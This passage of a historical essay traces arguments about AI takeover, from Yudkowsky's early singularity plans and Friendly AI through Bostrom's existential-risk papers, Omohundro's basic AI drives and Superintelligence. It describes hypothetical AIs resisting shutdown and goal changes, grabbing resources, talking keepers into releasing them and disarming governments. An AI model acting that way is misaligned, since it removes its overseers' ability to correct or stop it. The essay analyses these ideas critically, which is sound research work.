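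An example he used to explain his method shows why this matters. One action leads to nanotechnological war with a probability of 30% and to the singularity with a probability of 50%. A more cautious action leads to war with a probability of 20% and to the singularity with a probability of 45%. Yudkowsky left the values open. Suppose war is worth 0, a good singularity is worth 1, and surviving without either is worth n. Let q be the chance that the singularity kills everyone, and count that as 0 too. The cautious action is better if

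0.45 × (1 − q) + 0.35 × n > 0.50 × (1 − q) + 0.20 × n

which simplifies to n > (1 − q) ÷ 3. If the singularity is perfectly safe, caution is better only if ordinary survival is worth more than a third of a good singularity. If there is a 50% chance that it kills everyone, ordinary survival needs to be worth only a sixth. The more dangerous the singularity is, the stronger the case for caution becomes. But this works only for someone who counts human extinction as a loss even when a superintelligence survives it, and Yudkowsky did not clearly do so.

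The race also made less sense than he thought. In his plan the seed AI invents nanotechnology within days, so winning the race would make the dangerous technology arrive sooner and put a superintelligence in charge of it. That would help only if the superintelligence used it well. He admitted that he had difficulty visualizing how nanotechnology would lead to war and had found no account of the stages it would go through. The 2010 deadline passed, and as of December 2026 nobody has built nanotechnological weapons.

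### The Singularity Institute and Friendly AI

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence opened in July 2000. Yudkowsky had estimated that starting it would take about $100,000, and had written that he was "extremely reluctant" to be its founder because he wanted to work on the AI. Burden and colleagues write that he founded it with the mission of building safe advanced AI. That describes what the institute became better than it describes the original plan, which was to reach the singularity before nanotechnology destroyed the world. In a note added after the institute opened, Yudkowsky replaced the volunteers and the industry in his plan with a private research team, because he now thought a seed AI might take fewer resources, and if anything he expected to finish sooner.

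In Yudkowsky's original plan, the later versions of the software would have a safe goal system, with almost all the precautions a real AI would need. But he had treated this as one engineering requirement among many.

Yudkowsky first published the *Principles* in January 2000 and revised them in April 2001, and they contain both his old view and his new one. He still thought that humanity's best chance was to create the singularity as fast as possible. He still argued that a "Shiva-Singularity", in which superintelligence was certain to exterminate humanity, might be a goal that everyone could share, because dying to create something better was less pointless than dying of old age. But he also wrote that he had once been sure superintelligent meant super-ethical, and that with "the invention of Friendly AI, things have gotten a bit more complicated". If no objective morality existed, he would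 now choose a future in which every human being could keep growing without limit.

Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's name for an AI designed to have and keep goals that benefit people. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) asked how to build one, which meant working out how an AI's psychology might differ from a person's and which of those differences its designers could control. In the design that Burden and colleagues describe, the AI's main goal is to become friendlier, and it revises its idea of friendliness based on experience. If a programmer tells it that it has misunderstood something, it can use the correction as evidence. A machine with a fixed goal, like the park-bench machine, would have no reason to accept the correction.

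This idea is attractive, but the machine still needs to know what counts as evidence about friendliness. If it learns that friendly actions are the ones its programmers praise, it might try to get praise in ways they would hate. The programmers would have to get the standard of evidence right before the machine could help with the rest.

The book also explained why so much depended on the first self-improving AI to surpass humans. In a passage that Burden and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky wrote that this AI would have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". He called this unavoidable and a direct consequence of how fast the AI could improve itself. He left open how far a Friendly AI would choose to use that power, for how long, and why.

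The claim about power depends on the claim about speed. With a loop gain of 0.5, or a gain of 1.1 and rounds that take a year, other projects could catch up and governments could step in. Sandberg's doubts about whether any group could get far enough ahead would then apply. But Yudkowsky had believed in a fast takeoff since at least 1998, and in 1999 he described a superintelligence disarming the world. In 2001 he still expected a superintelligence to be able to do this, but he no longer assumed that it would use this ability well without careful design.

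### What he remembered in 2008

Yudkowsky described his mistake in a series of blog posts in 2008, the year he also published a long essay on AI as a global risk. By his account, he had argued when he was younger that if anything is truly right, a superintelligence will probably discover what it is, and if nothing is, a world where an AI has killed everyone is no worse than this one. So he had seen no moral objection to building a superintelligence.

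Yudkowsky traced his doubts to a small question that occurred to him in 2000, whether some people might prefer that an AI not kill them even if life turned out to have no meaning. Such people would have a reason to oppose his project, so he began to work on what an AI should do if life had no meaning. He remembered changing his beliefs only gradually during this work, and finding new justifications for the old plan instead of admitting that he had been wrong.

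Someone who learns that the universe contains no objective morality still wants to live, and still wants her children to live. Yudkowsky's argument was flawed because it assumed that if no meaning would persuade every possible mind, nobody had anything to lose.

Yudkowsky's account broadly matches the documents, but the doubt about whether superintelligences would be moral arose more than a year earlier than he remembered. In an exchange with Bostrom in December 1998, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that if superintelligences were not bound by morality, "we have a REAL problem". Bostrom replied that he was not at all certain that being superintelligent implied being moral. The argument Yudkowsky retold also explains his lack of fear of AI better than it explains his hurry. In the *Plan*, the hurry came mostly from nanotechnology, and someone with no theory of morality could have shared it.

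The reversal is hard to date. Yudkowsky has advised readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, and called 2002 and 2003 "an iffy call". He thereby disowns *Creating Friendly AI* as well as the plans it was meant to correct. Burden and colleagues could not tell exactly when the institute stopped trying to speed up advanced AI and turned to the safety problems.

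Yudkowsky clearly reversed his view of how goals change. In 1998 he expected bad goals to wear away as a machine got smarter. He later argued that Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die and knows what the pill would do. For the same reason, Yudkowsky argued, a mind that can modify itself precisely will tend to keep its original goals. Bostrom had argued something close to this in 1997.

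However, Gandhi would refuse the pill only if he understood what it would do to him. A seed AI starts out less capable than a person and may rewrite itself clumsily at first, so it could change its goals without meaning to. Yudkowsky's old view that goals drift may therefore be partly right for the early stages, but he was wrong to assume that they would drift towards the truth about morality.

### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

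If the first superintelligence keeps its goals and can do almost anything, somebody has to decide what those goals should be. Yudkowsky's answer was *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Burden and colleagues quote his definition, which begins "our wish if we knew more, thought faster". It also supposes that people have come closer to their own ideals and have matured further in one another's company. He proposed that the AI should work out what people would want under those conditions and act where their wishes agree.

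Suppose a village asks a superintelligence for a dam because everyone believes it will prevent floods, but it would make them worse. If the villagers knew more, they would not want the dam, so the AI doesn't build it. Suppose instead that the dam would work but would also put the old church under water. The villagers think about it for years, with all the facts, and still disagree. Their wishes do not cohere, so the AI has no instruction to carry out.

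In 1998 Yudkowsky expected smarter minds to agree because they would all discover the same moral truth. The 2004 proposal also depends on what smarter minds would want, but it starts from the wishes of actual people and does not assume they will all come to agree. A superintelligence that followed it could not decide by itself that humanity's atoms would be more valuable if used for something else, because it would first have to find that people, on reflection, wanted this.

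Yudkowsky's proposal left much unsettled. Burden and colleagues ask how much of humanity must agree before wishes count as coherent, and note that he intended a design philosophy rather than a blueprint. If 60% of the village would give up the church, the AI might build the dam or do nothing, depending on a threshold that somebody has to choose. Somebody also has to choose how much more people are supposed to know. Five more years of thought might change someone's mind about a dam, but a million years might produce a being she would not recognize as herself and might not want speaking for her.

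The proposal also leaves the problem of consent unsolved. A superintelligence that carried it out could still disarm the world's governments overnight, as in the *Plan*, if it calculated that people would want this after enough reflection. It might be right, but nobody would have agreed to the disarmament yet when it happened.

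## Existential risk and the singleton: why takeover was the outcome to prevent

Nick Bostrom agreed with Yudkowsky that the first superintelligence could probably disarm the world's governments. In four papers written between 2001 and 2005, he explained why so much depended on such a machine's goals. Most of the ideas were already familiar. I. J. Good had described runaway improvement, Vinge had argued that nobody could keep such a machine locked up, and Bostrom himself had expected a superintelligence to keep the values its makers gave it. Bostrom now connected these ideas to a new question about which disasters humanity could never recover from.

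### Disasters with no second try

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. His examples were:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

A terminal disaster kills its victims or ruins their prospects for good, as a life sentence does to a person or permanent enslavement to a people. An existential risk is global and terminal, threatening to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A worldwide Nazi-style regime that lasted ten years would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover. Neither would an AI that seized power and ruled badly for ten years, so Bostrom's case against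 a bad takeover depends on the takeover lasting.

People have learned to manage epidemics, earthquakes and car crashes by changing their habits and institutions after repeated disasters. Bostrom pointed out that this trial and error cannot work for existential disasters, because either nobody is left to learn from the mistake or the survivors can no longer put it right. People have to foresee such disasters and take precautions before the first one happens. He expected too few people to do this, partly because it is hard to take seriously a kind of disaster that nobody has seen, and partly because precautions also protect those who contribute nothing to them.

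He also argued that a danger can be worth acting on even if it later turns out to have been impossible. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It couldn't have, but Bostrom still counted it as the first existential risk that humans created, because people have to decide using what they know at the time. By the same reasoning, only very strong doubt that superintelligence is possible would justify ignoring it. However, this standard counts a wide range of dangers as risks, and Bostrom's own list includes the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody switches it off.

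### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom divided existential disasters into four classes. He defined three of them in terms of posthumanity, roughly a society of beings with much greater abilities than people have now.

| Class | What happens | An example from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly | A badly programmed superintelligence kills everyone |
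| Crunch | Humans survive but never reach posthumanity | A world government uses advanced surveillance to stop progress for good |
| Shriek | A posthuman world achieves only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable | A superintelligence takes over and carries out faulty goals |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilization gradually loses the things people value | Competition eliminates every activity that isn't productive |

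Bostrom ranked a badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the bangs, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in. In his example, someone asks the machine to solve a mathematical problem, but its programmers have mistakenly made a means to an end its ultimate goal. It converts all the matter in the solar system, including the person who asked, into a giant calculating device.

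This example fits Bostrom's definition of a bang poorly. The calculating device is intelligent and comes from Earth, so intelligent life from Earth has not died out. The definition also implies that if robots replaced humanity and lived as well as Moravec hoped, that would not be an existential disaster, even with no humans left. Bostrom may not have intended this, since he also wrote that an existential risk imperils humankind as a whole.

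A superintelligence that works as its makers intended can also cause a shriek. If a small group controlled the first one and used it to take over the world, everyone's future might reflect only that group's peculiar values. The same could happen if one person copied their mind into a computer, made the copy superintelligent and stopped anyone else from doing so.

Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25%. He called this a subjective opinion and did not say how much of the risk came from superintelligence. He also suspected that fiction distorts people's sense of which dangers are realistic. Films often show heroes fighting off robot warriors, but rarely show humanity dying out without warning, because that would be less entertaining.

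### The paperclip machine

In 1998 Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal was park benches, but he found it hard to see why anyone would build one. His *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) described how such a machine could be built by accident. In his example, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing a machine's goals, so that it tries to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. People and everything they depend on take up material that the machine could use, so it threatens them even though it doesn't hate anybody.

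Burden and colleagues describe Bostrom's argument that asking for fewer paperclips might not solve the problem. A machine built to make exactly a million paperclips can never be completely certain that it has made a million, so it counts them repeatedly and may turn the whole planet into equipment for counting. This follows only if its goal rewards tiny gains in certainty. If its makers told it to stop once it was 99% sure, it would have much less reason to go on.

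The mistake would matter less if people could stop the machine. Bostrom expected it to quickly develop almost any technology people can already foresee. These included weapons "probably capable of safely disarming a nuclear power", precise control over human moods and motives, and space probes that copy themselves. He thought the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years.

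Keeping the machine on an isolated computer might not help either, because it could talk its keepers into releasing it. Bostrom cited "preliminary experimental evidence" from a role-playing game in which Yudkowsky played the machine and persuaded his guard to let him out. The guard in a game has nothing real to lose, so this is weak evidence of what a guard would do if the danger were real.

Bostrom recommended giving the machine philanthropy as its single, clearly stated top goal. He repeated his argument that a superintelligence would keep its values, so a friendly machine would stay friendly. By the same argument, the paperclip machine would resist any attempt to give it better values.

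He admitted that this reasoning need not apply to humans, who have many competing drives and perhaps no top goal. It applies to a machine only if its designers give it a top goal. The AI systems of 2026 mostly learn their behaviour from examples and feedback, and no line of their code states a top goal.

Bostrom thought a philanthropic machine should give at least all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, a significant share of the benefits. He was less worried about the exact shares, because the machine might produce so much that even a tiny share would give someone a very long and very good life. He also thought people would not have to define the goal perfectly, because they could ask the machine what they would have wanted if they had thought about it for a very long time. Yudkowsky proposed a similar idea, Coherent Extrapolated Volition, the following year. But asking the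 machine helps only if it is already motivated to answer honestly and act on the answer. Good's plan to let a docile machine explain how to control it had the same problem.

### How much delay is safety worth?

Bostrom's other argument of 2003 concerned how much humanity could lose. He pointed out that stars are constantly burning energy that an advanced civilization could use to support people, and called this loss astronomical waste. Suppose our supercluster of galaxies contains 10¹³ stars, and 10¹⁰ people could live around each one. If each person lives for a century, which is about 3.2 × 10⁹ seconds, then every second of delay in settling the supercluster costs

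10¹³ × 10¹⁰ ÷ (3.2 × 10⁹) ≈ 3 × 10¹³ lives

Thirty trillion lives a second looks like an overwhelming reason to hurry. Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion, because galaxies last for billions of years and any delay that people could cause would be tiny by comparison. Suppose the stars will remain usable for a billion years, and humanity has a 75% chance of surviving to use them. Going more slowly would raise this to 76%. A delay of d years is worth it if

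0.76 × (1,000,000,000 − d) > 0.75 × 1,000,000,000

and this holds for any delay shorter than about 13 million years. A delay of ten years would be worth it even if it raised the chance of survival by only one in a hundred million. For someone who wants as many good lives as possible, Bostrom made reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four", a line quoted in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organization Forethought. Later writers have shifted the meaning of his phrase. According to the EA Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, they typically use it for what humanity would lose by never expanding successfully, rather than for the cost of delay.

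The answer changes if only people alive today count. A long delay would then be terrible, because everyone would die of old age before the benefits arrived. In 2003 Bostrom said someone with this view would have to balance the risk of dying in a catastrophe against the risk of dying while waiting. He worked out this balance in his 2026 paper on timing and found that the best delay was usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk was very high and safety research was slow. He has said that he would not endorse counting only people alive today, all things considered, but that this view may be one part of a better one. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström still called the paper's position abhorrent in present circumstances.

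In *Ethical Issues*, also from 2003, Bostrom advised people to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". His reason for hurrying was also safety, so this is consistent with his argument about delay, though it may seem to contradict it. Like Yudkowsky, he feared that people would use nanotechnology for war or terrorism, and he thought a superintelligence could prevent this. Suppose nanotechnology has a 20% chance of destroying humanity and superintelligence has a 30% chance. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both dangers, and its chance of survival is 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%. If superintelligence comes first, the chance is 70%, because a superintelligence that goes well removes the danger from nanotechnology.

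The advice fails if hurrying makes superintelligence much more dangerous. In this example, if hurrying raised the risk from superintelligence from 30% to more than 44%, it would be better to face nanotechnology first.

### One power at the top

A superintelligence could protect humanity from everyone else's weapons only if it could overrule everyone else. Bostrom had been calling such a power a "singleton" since 1998. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defined it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it controls the main features of its territory, including taxation.

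A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Even a moral code could count, if everyone followed it and enforced it on everyone else. People might hardly notice a machine singleton, because it could enforce a few background rules, such as a ban on war, and leave them to pursue their own goals.

Bostrom wanted a good singleton mainly because some problems may be impossible to solve without one. Two countries might both prefer a world without some terrible weapon, but each might build it for fear that the other will. A singleton could stop both. It could also prevent the kind of whimper that worried him most. Machine minds can copy themselves almost instantly, so those that devote everything to growth would soon outnumber those that spend some of their time on music or friendship. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom suggested taxing the minds that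 never stop working. But societies without the tax would outcompete those with it, so it might work only under a singleton.

The danger of a singleton is that "all the eggs are in one basket", as Bostrom put it. If one country is badly run, other countries can overtake it or invade it, its people can leave, and its reformers can point to better places. Under a bad singleton, people would have no other country to move to or copy. Bostrom still thought a singleton would probably form eventually, partly because of the long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to states and international organizations. That trend is not very steady, because the number of independent countries has more than doubled since 1945.

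Bostrom had no objection in principle to a machine being in charge. He listed a friendly superintelligence among the possible good singletons, and Yudkowsky had planned for such a machine to disarm the world. Both feared a machine with the wrong goals but hoped that one with the right goals would remove other dangers.

Bostrom's definition of an existential disaster also didn't depend on whether people had consented to it. A friendly superintelligence that carried out Yudkowsky's plan and then let people live as they liked would have taken over without causing an existential disaster. A world government that froze technology forever would be an existential disaster even if voters everywhere had elected it, and no takeover would have occurred. People who value human self-government for its own sake have a reason to oppose even the friendly superintelligence, and Bostrom's classification doesn't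 account for that reason.

### The argument step by step

Bostrom did not set out the whole case for preventing a bad takeover as a list in these papers, but together they supply every step:

1. The first superintelligence gets so far ahead that nobody can stop it.
2. It pursues whatever goals its makers gave it, because being intelligent does not make it good.
3. Its makers give it goals that are hostile or indifferent to people, either by mistake or because they want it to serve only themselves.
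4. It prevents anyone from changing its goals or switching it off.
5. Nothing can dislodge it afterwards, so the result is permanent.

Bostrom's argument that a machine would protect its goals is strong for any machine that has a clear top goal and understands what changing that goal would do. His argument about badly chosen goals is weaker, because he gave vivid examples of them but little evidence about how often competent programmers would choose them.

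Bostrom wrote only that the first superintelligence would "quite possibly" be unrivalled. The claim that it would have such a lead, which he later called a decisive strategic advantage, depends mostly on how fast the last stage of development goes. Sandberg's 1998 doubts apply if that stage takes years rather than days.

An argument with five steps can fail at any one of them. If each step has an 80% chance of being true given the steps before it, the conclusion has a probability of about 33%. If each has a 50% chance, the probability falls to about 3%. Bostrom wrote that even a 1% probability of existential disaster would deserve very serious attention because so much is at stake. He could therefore be quite doubtful about every step and still think the risk deserved that attention.

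### Would it last?

Bostrom's claim that a singleton could be permanent needs more support than he gave it. He wrote that one "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies allowed it to prevent every internal challenge. A machine could outlast a human dictator because it need not age, can staff its government with copies of itself instead of generals who may turn disloyal, and has no foreign enemies to invade it. But the copies might not all stay loyal for a billion years, especially if they are thousands of light years apart and cannot easily check on one another.

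The objection matters little in the case of the paperclip machine, because human extinction would be permanent even if the machine later broke down. It matters more if people survive under bad rule, since they might one day escape. If they did, the takeover could have been horrific for centuries without being an existential disaster.

If permanence is easy to achieve, Bostrom's argument has a different problem, because people could make many other things permanent too. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* gives the example of dividing up the stars. Even if the first owners later traded star systems or gave some away, the original division would strongly influence who ended up with what. The article puts the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at over one in three, so such decisions might come soon. A reader asked in reply whether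 any set of values would last if several undying institutions with conflicting values had to coexist.

### Do the stakes outweigh everything else?

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. *Beyond Existential Risk* offers a counterexample. Small terrorist groups have acquired weapons that could kill everyone, which creates a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would reduce the risk to zero, but it would also be more authoritarian and less diverse, and would make the future 5% worse forever. If the future without it is worth 100 points, creating the government changes the expected value by

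(0.01 × 100) + (1.00 × −5) = −4

The first part is the gain from a better chance of survival, and the second is the loss from a worse future. Under maxipok, the government is the right choice because only the chance of survival counts.

The rule works well if almost every possible future is either very good or nearly worthless, because then little matters except which kind humanity gets. Bostrom has suggested that many fairly good civilizations would gradually approach the best one, much as he had expected in 1998 that history would settle onto a track. *Beyond Existential Risk* offers the counterexample of an immortal dictator, whose world could be anywhere from wonderful to dreadful depending on what the dictator wants. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post that argues for the same conclusion, replied that most of the permanent changes worth worrying about would leave the future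 less than 10% as good as it could have been, and so would count as existential disasters anyway. The commenter allowed for exceptions, and the world government that loses 5% of the future's value is clearly one.

Critics also worry that people could use such large stakes to justify harm. Bostrom argued that if a country insisted on developing dangerous nanotechnology without safeguards, other countries should be ready to attack it first as a last resort, even if it had not used violence. He called the world wars "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. He also said that the attack had to be no larger than necessary and that maxipok was not an absolute principle. But if a tiny reduction in existential risk outweighs any ordinary harm, people can justify nearly any harm by claiming, perhaps wrongly, that it reduces the risk.

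The enormous numbers also depend on humanity being fairly safe once it has survived the present danger. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% in every century forever. Humanity can then expect to survive this many more centuries:

0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 9

Removing this century's risk completely raises the total to 10 centuries. The extra century of human life is worth a great deal, but far less than a billion years of life among the stars. The astronomical figures hold only if something keeps the risk close to zero for millions of years. Spreading out across many stars might help, but Bostrom's main hope was a good singleton or a friendly superintelligence. His strongest argument for being careful with superintelligence therefore depends partly on how much good he expected a superintelligence to do.

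Some people reject the arithmetic because they think value has an upper limit. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a free and happy society of a hundred billion people, and suggests that few of us would trade it for a gamble with a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of extinction. Someone who agrees can still want to prevent a bad takeover, because more than eight billion people are alive today, and reducing the chance that a machine kills everyone by one percentage point would save, on average, more than 80 million of them.

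## Superintelligence (2014): the takeover argument at book length

By 2005 Nick Bostrom had published every step of the argument for preventing a bad takeover, but two of the steps had little support. He had relied mostly on stories, such as the paperclip machine, to show that a seemingly harmless goal could be dangerous, and he had written only that the first superintelligence would "quite possibly" be unrivalled. Three sources from 2008 addressed these gaps. Bostrom (2014) drew on all three in *Superintelligence*, which expanded the argument into a book.

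### A chess robot and its off switch

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued that almost any goal could make a machine dangerous. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have "drives", tendencies that appear unless someone deliberately counteracts them. He presented the paper in Memphis in March 2008. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives a short version of the argument, using a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

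If someone turns the robot off, it plays no more chess, so it has a reason to prevent this. Energy and computing power would help it play more and better, so it has a reason to acquire them, even if they belong to someone else. If it came to prefer draughts, it would play less chess, so it has a reason to protect its goal. A better algorithm would improve every future game, so it has a strong reason to rewrite itself. Omohundro doubted that programmers could simply forbid rewriting, because a robot that wasn't allowed to change its own code might write a second program to do its thinking.

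He also explained why a machine with inconsistent preferences should become more consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will keep driving in circles. If each trip costs $50, she spends $150 to end up back where she started. Rivals can exploit inconsistencies like this, so a machine that can inspect its own design has a reason to remove them before that happens.

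Omohundro admitted a few exceptions to the rule that machines protect their goals. One came from the researcher Carl Shulman, who suggested that a machine in a conflict might gain by giving itself a real desire for revenge and showing that desire to its opponent, because its threats would then be believable.

*AI prediction case study 5* splits Omohundro's thesis into a weak claim, that an AI could end up with these drives, and a strong claim, that it very likely would. It says he gives strong evidence for the weak claim. The strong claim depends on what engineers build. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) objects that a program's goals have no meaning outside the space it searches. This is true of ordinary chess programs, which search board positions that don't include the program's own power supply. But Omohundro was describing a system that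 chooses actions in the physical world. Even then the details of the goal matter, since a robot whose goal covered only the current game would have no reason to avoid being switched off afterwards.

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalled that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the argument, while some people at his lectures stood up, red in the face, and screamed.

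### Smiling faces and first movers

Yudkowsky (2006) drafted a chapter on AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book co-edited by Bostrom. He thought the greatest danger was that people conclude too early that they understand AI. They picture it as a kind of person, even when they know better. Old science fiction magazines made a similar mistake when they showed insect-like aliens carrying off women, which assumes that a giant bug would be attracted to women. Yudkowsky wrote that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia, so you can't predict much about what something will do just from knowing that it is intelligent.

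He illustrated the problem this creates for designers with a story he admitted might be apocryphal. Army researchers trained a neural network on 100 photographs to spot camouflaged tanks, and it then sorted 100 new photographs perfectly. But it failed the army's own tests, because the photographers had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognize the weather.

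The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed training machines to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and making human happiness their basic motive. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might behave well while it was weak, because it could get smiles only by pleasing people, but might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces once it was powerful. Hibbard replied that the comparison with the tank network did not apply to reinforcement learning in general, in which a machine learns from rewards. He had also proposed a later design in which people's expressions of agreement would correct the machine's idea of happiness.

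Yudkowsky again compared self-improvement to a chain reaction, this time using the first nuclear reactor. In Chicago in 1942, physicists stacked uranium and graphite in layers, and the pile could not sustain a reaction until they added the 57th. Whether the reaction sustained itself depended on how many further fissions each fission caused on average. At an average of 0.9994, one fission leads to about 1,700 in total before the reaction dies out, while at 1.0006 the reaction keeps growing. By analogy, steady work by programmers could produce a sudden jump in intelligence, though Yudkowsky still had no measurement of the equivalent number for AI.

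Yudkowsky concluded from this that if AI systems all improve slowly, it may be enough for most of them to be friendly, because they can help restrain the rest. If one can jump far ahead, everything depends on the first one to do so, which means only one project has to get the design right, but it has to do so on its first attempt. He preferred to prepare for the jump, because that work would still be useful if progress was slow, whereas a plan that relied on slow progress would fail completely if the jump came.

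### Hanson's tool company

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated this jump with Robin Hanson, the economist who had organized the 1998 discussion of Vinge. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself very quickly.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which makes tools for making tools. It keeps its main improvements secret and uses each one to produce the next, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor to believe in this plan, then described Douglas Engelbart, who had come close to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and by 1968 his team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. They had an enormous head start with the most powerful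 invention of the century, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak, because a computer mouse makes an engineer somewhat more productive but doesn't change her brain. He used the human brain as his precedent instead, since it had allowed one species to far surpass all the others.

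Hanson also listed factors that affect how far a winner pulls ahead. Leaks, shared standards and dependence on suppliers narrow the gap, while a design that depends on a few crucial choices widens it. One early form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth. Farming and industry produced much less lopsided results. Hanson attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily, and he found the trend encouraging. Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added to it. For example, an AI that took over badly defended computers could then defend them against other AIs.

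### What Bostrom meant by superintelligence

Bostrom thought superintelligence somewhat likely to arrive this century, but he did not claim that a breakthrough was near. He warned in his preface that many of the book's points were probably wrong. He kept roughly his earlier definition of superintelligence, but now distinguished three forms. A speed superintelligence thinks as people do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence thinks better. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds, organized so well that together they far outperform anything that exists today.

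In 1998 Bostrom said that companies and the scientific community could not be superintelligences because they were not intellects. In the book he accepted that a sufficiently improved network of people could be a collective superintelligence, though existing institutions fell far short. He still expected machine intelligence to surpass such networks eventually, partly because engineers can copy it, edit it and give it more memory.

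### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Earlier writers had argued about whether self-improvement would run away. Bostrom gave them a common formula:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The effort comes from the project's own staff, from the rest of the world and, increasingly, from the system itself. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point at which the system contributes more than everyone else combined.

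In his main example, people supply a constant effort c, and the system doubles in capability every 18 months before the crossover. For constant effort to produce steady doubling, recalcitrance must fall as capability rises, so Bostrom set it at 1/I, where I is the system's capability. He also assumed that the system puts all its intelligence into improving itself. From the crossover on,

dI/dt = (c + I) ÷ (1/I) = (c + I) × I

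The next three doublings take 7.5 months, less than five months, and less than three months. Within 18 months the system is a thousand times as capable as it was at the crossover. The equation then gives infinity, though Bostrom noted that physical limits would prevent this.

The result depends heavily on recalcitrance continuing to fall. Suppose everything is the same up to the crossover, and only the recalcitrance afterwards differs:

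| Recalcitrance after the crossover | First doubling | Thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps falling as capability rises | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| Stays where it was | 10.5 months | 13 years |
| Rises in proportion to capability | 15 months | over 2,000 years |

All three systems improve themselves, and they might be hard to tell apart after the first year or so. Only the first explodes on the timescale that worried Bostrom, though 13 years would still be quick for most institutions.

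Bostrom gave several reasons why recalcitrance might drop at about human level. The project could buy far more hardware once the software worked, and the machine could rapidly absorb the contents of the internet. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on the book in 2014, asked why a machine that could read extremely fast wouldn't already have read most of the internet on its way to human level. The commenter was right, since companies trained their language models on internet text from the start. They also used as much hardware as they could afford, so both one-off gains came early. Another comment called the case for a fast takeoff weak because Bostrom never estimated how much the effort would grow or where the crossover lay.

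### How large a lead would be decisive?

Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Whether any project gets one depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the time separating competitors. For six military and space technologies of the Cold War, he found that the second superpower followed the first by between one month (putting a person in space) and 60 months (missiles with several independently aimed warheads). If a takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second begins, but if it lasts decades, several projects will go through it together.

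A takeoff of about a year might or might not give one project a decisive lead. Suppose a project needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and that its nearest rival is six months behind. The leader reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, three months before the rival reaches the crossover. Although both projects are in the takeoff at the same time, the leader ends up far ahead because the gap widens when progress speeds up.

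The United States had the atomic bomb about four years before the Soviet Union and did not conquer the world, as Sandberg had pointed out in 1998. Bostrom thought an AI might behave differently. Governments are divided and cautious, while an AI's parts could be perfectly loyal to the whole, and the AI might accept a gamble that no president would.

In *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), from the same reading group, Joshua Fox suggested that the Americans could have dominated the world if they had used their few bombs on Soviet cities and quickly made more. Another reader replied that the Soviet Union had recently survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. Fox also cited the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires by a few hundred men. Others objected that the Spanish had help from disease and many local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo answered years later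 that an AI could find allies too, by advising one side in a human war.

### Goals, means and the treacherous turn

Bostrom also named two ideas about motives, which he had set out in a 2012 paper. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. He had made the same point in 1998 with his example of the park-bench machine. The thesis implies that a machine need not become good as it becomes more intelligent. But because it concerns only which minds are possible, it does not show that engineers are likely to build a bad one.

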